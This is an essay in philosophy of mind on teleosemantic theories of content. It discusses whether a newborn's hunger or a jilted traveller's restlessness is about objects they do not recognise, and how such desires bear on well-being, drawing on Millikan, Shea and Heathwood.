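Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have turned this difficulty into a general objection, which Mann and Pain (2022) set out and try to answer in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Hutto and Myin accept that evolved states keep track of things and guide behaviour, and that these states can fail. But they argue that a state has content only if it can be true or false and represents its object under some description. They think functions provide neither. They conclude that the simplest minds are directed at things without representing them, and that content comes only with social practices such as making claims.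 On this view, a newborn's hunger could be directed at milk but would have no content.

Critics argue that adding a function to a correlation does not turn it into content that can be true or false. Smoke correlates with fire, but giving it the function of doing so would not make it true or false. Mann and Pain accept that this may be a problem for Dretske and Neander. They reply that Millikan starts from a different relation, a mapping rule that a signal is *supposed* to follow because its producer and consumer evolved together. A bee's dance is false if there is no nectar at the place the rule assigns to it, and true by luck if a confused bee happens to dance correctly.

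John Haugeland described a case that seems to show that this is not enough for truth. A species of bird has come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Because of a flaw in their visual systems, the birds also avoid an edible kind with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because this is how a normal bird's detector works. He thought real representation requires a commitment to treating objects as consistent, as people do when they check a colour in several ways. Mann and Pain answer that he never shows such a commitment could not itself depend on functions. A defender of Millikan could also say that the birds' signal represents a butterfly as poisonous, since avoiding butterflies has helped the birds only when the butterflies were poisonous. Every normal bird would then be wrong about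 the striped ones.

Mann and Pain worry that the disagreement about truth may be only verbal. Both sides can describe a frog's eye and tongue the same way, and both accept that something has gone wrong when the frog snaps at a shadow. They differ over whether to call the frog's signal false. Mann and Pain think the second demand, that content must include a description, keeps the dispute from being merely verbal.

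Suppose Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died, and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Fred's neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset. He does not know that Twain was Clemens. If the content of a belief is only what would make it true, Fred already believed what the grocer told him, and it is hard to see why he is upset now. Followers of Frege say that his new belief has a different content because it presents the man in a different way.

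Mann and Pain reply that Fred has two separate ideas of one man. Millikan calls such ideas "unicepts" and thinks their function is to help people recognise the same thing again. Fred's affection for his neighbour involves only one of them, so only a belief that uses that idea upsets him. His two beliefs have the same content but different effects. Mann and Pain admit that someone could accept Millikan's theory of content without accepting unicepts, so the theory of content does not solve the puzzle by itself, but it is compatible with a solution.

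This works well for many human desires. Oedipus also wanted to marry Jocasta, not knowing she was his mother. If he had one idea of Jocasta and another of his mother, he could act on his desire to marry Jocasta without applying to her his belief that men must not marry their mothers. On this account, he got what he wanted and was horrified when he learned that both ideas were of the same woman. That seems a better description than saying his desire was never satisfied.

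Other desires need a description in their content. A diner who wants to complain to the manager, whoever that is, would not be satisfied by complaining to a woman who gave up the job yesterday. Similarly, wanting to find Atlantis is different from wanting to find El Dorado, although neither place exists. Function theorists can build these contents out of simpler ideas, such as managing a restaurant or a city made of gold. They have a harder time explaining what Fred shares with a stranger who has also heard of Twain only as a writer. We would say that the two think of Twain in the same way, but a theory that mentions only the ideas in each person's head does not explain what makes this true.

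If the content of a desire need not include a description, philosophers do not have to decide whether a newborn wants milk as food, as a white liquid, or as whatever will stop her hunger.

### How the past could explain what someone does now

A thirsty woman goes to the tap because she wants water. On a historical theory, her state is a desire for water because similar states made her ancestors drink. But her legs move because of the present state of her nerves, not because of what similar states did in her ancestors. Swampman, who has no ancestors, would walk to the tap in the same way. So the content of her desire, as historical theories define it, seems unable to explain why she goes to the tap.

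Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, gives the best reply, although he does not defend a purely historical theory. He accepts that we could in principle describe everything that happens inside a system, and all its movements, without mentioning content, but holds that content explains how the system manages to deal with the world around it.

He illustrates the point with a contrived device that takes shapes from the two halves of a screen. It cuts each shape on the left into as many pieces as there are shapes on the right, cuts each shape on the right into as many pieces as there are shapes on the left, and joins the pieces in pairs. Suppose there are two shapes on the left with a total area of 10 square centimetres, and three on the right with a total area of 20. The device makes six pieces from each side and joins them into six new shapes with a total area of 30. It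 has both multiplied two by three and added 10 to 20. The number of shapes matters if a teacher is using the device to show children how to multiply, and the area matters if a printer is using it to work out how much ink he needs. Nothing inside the device changes, but we need to know which job it is doing to explain how it succeeds and what would count as a mistake.

In the same way, the woman's nerves explain how her legs move, and her desire for water explains why the walk succeeded when she reached a working tap and would have failed if the pipes had been dry. Her history also explains why she has a state so well suited to getting water.

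This reply conflicts with the ordinary view that wanting water is part of what makes someone go to the tap. The function theorist can say that the state that is a desire for water makes her go, but not that she goes because the state is for water. It is also unclear how much the reply depends on history, since the teacher and the printer give Shea's device its job by how they use it now. Theorists who keep functions but don't require a history of selection, whose views *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* discusses, could therefore accept nearly everything in the reply.

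A historical explanation is most convincing when the history is the agent's own, as with Dretske's trained rat. If the woman has found water at this tap before, that helps explain why she goes there today. Natural selection explains why human beings get thirsty, which is a different matter from why this woman is thirsty this afternoon.

### One kind of content or two

Some philosophers think function explains the content of simple states but not of beliefs and desires. Shea's 2018 book, which leaves beliefs and desires aside, opens with Martin Davies's remark that correlation and function might explain what lower-level states are about but are unlikely to work for beliefs.

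One reason for the doubt is that beliefs and desires have no fixed use. Each pattern of a honeybee's dance sends the other bees to a particular place, so we can ask what that place had to contain for the flight to be worthwhile. But someone who wants coffee may go to a kitchen, go to a café or do nothing, depending on what else she wants and believes. In his earlier article, Shea points out that if desires just feed into general reasoning, it is hard to see how each could have a specific function that settles its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the problem of sophisticated concepts. Quarks, for example, are in everything, so no ancestor can have done better than its rivals by responding to quarks.

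Shea suggests that there may be no single answer to what makes a state about something. He distinguishes the contents of a whole person's states, which can be conscious and give her reasons, from those of states in parts of her brain, which are not conscious and don't give her reasons. He would rather begin with contents that successful scientific theories rely on than with intuitions about what frogs represent. In one series of experiments, people chose rapidly between options that paid off only some of the time. Rival theories could predict the same choices but differ on which quantities the brain calculates to make them. Researchers compared these quantities with brain scans, trial by trial, and found strong support for one theory of how people learn from rewards. Shea hopes that simpler cases like this will eventually help to explain beliefs and desires.

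Separating simple, function-based content from richer kinds would let a function theorist say that a newborn's hunger is about milk without claiming that the newborn wants milk as an adult does. The theorist also wouldn't need to find a history of selection behind every thought about quarks.

The division still has to be drawn somewhere, as does the line between the simpler kind of content and no content. Tyler Burge objects that function-based theories attribute representations even to plants and bacteria, where representations explain nothing. Artiga replies that Burge assumes what he needs to prove. Schulte proposes that sensory representation requires perceptual constancy, the ability to register a thing's size or colour as the same when its effect on the senses changes. For example, we see a ball as the same size as it rolls away, even though its image on the eye shrinks. Butlin requires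 only that one process generate behaviour and a separate one adjust it to the surroundings. Either condition would exclude many simple organisms, but neither distinguishes a baby's hunger from an adult's desire.

The bigger problem with having two kinds of content is that simple states have to combine with beliefs. A woman goes to the tap because she is thirsty and believes that water comes out of it. If her thirst is about water in one way and her belief is about water in another, we need to explain how the two combine. A baby also grows into an adult without any obvious moment when one kind of content replaces the other.

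The division would also weaken the case that adults can desire objects they do not recognise. If the newborn wants milk only in the simpler sense, her case does not show that Russell's jilted traveller could want revenge without knowing it. He can think about revenge, and his desire for it would have to be one that can guide the plans of a whole person. A theory that explained only the simpler kind of content would not explain that desire.

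### Whether getting an unrecognised object is good for someone

Many philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If people can want things they do not recognise, this theory seems to imply that they can benefit from getting them.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends the theory but thinks that only some desires count. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance asking for company. Gosling visits the man with a sinking heart. He wanted to go in the sense that he chose to, but in another sense he did not want to go at all, because only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood calls the first sort of wanting behavioural desire, a disposition to try to get something. He calls the second genuine attraction, which involves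 finding a thing appealing and tending to view it with pleasure.

Heathwood argues that only satisfying the second sort of desire makes a person better off. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, but takes no interest in doing so. It is hard to believe that his life goes better each time he turns one on. Heathwood says the same about a being that plays chess to win but would not mind losing. He accepts that it does better if it wins, but only in the sense in which a car does better with fresh oil, which he thinks has no moral importance.

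Having a function is different from both sorts of wanting, being disposed to act and finding something appealing. Before her first feed, a newborn's hunger may have the function of getting milk, and she is disposed to suck, but she may not find milk appealing because she has never come across it. Once she tastes it she probably will, and on Heathwood's theory she could then begin to benefit from enjoying it, whether or not her hunger had been for milk all along.

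The jilted traveller is a harder case. Suppose that while he is at sea, the woman who left him is jilted herself, and he drowns before the news reaches him. If satisfying any desire is good for a person, and his restlessness had the function of bringing about revenge, then her being jilted was good for him. That is difficult to believe if the idea of revenge never appealed to him. It is easier to believe if he used to daydream about her being unhappy, because he was then attracted to what he wanted, even though he did not recognise it as the cause of his restlessness. In this respect he would resemble a man who is attracted to the prospect of his grandchildren prospering after his death, although he will never know whether they do.

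The traveller's revenge could still count even if he never felt its appeal. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, wrote that what is good for a person must be connected with "what he would find in some degree compelling or attractive", and the traveller would have been delighted by the news. But Heathwood prefers to count the desires people actually have, and there is good reason to be cautious about counting those they would have. The child who badly wanted to taste her father's coffee might have loved hot chocolate if someone had given her some, but it doesn't follow that she already wanted it.

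A function theorist could reply that milk is good for a newborn because it nourishes her, whatever she feels about it. This is surely true, but it would be just as true if her hunger were a drive with no object.
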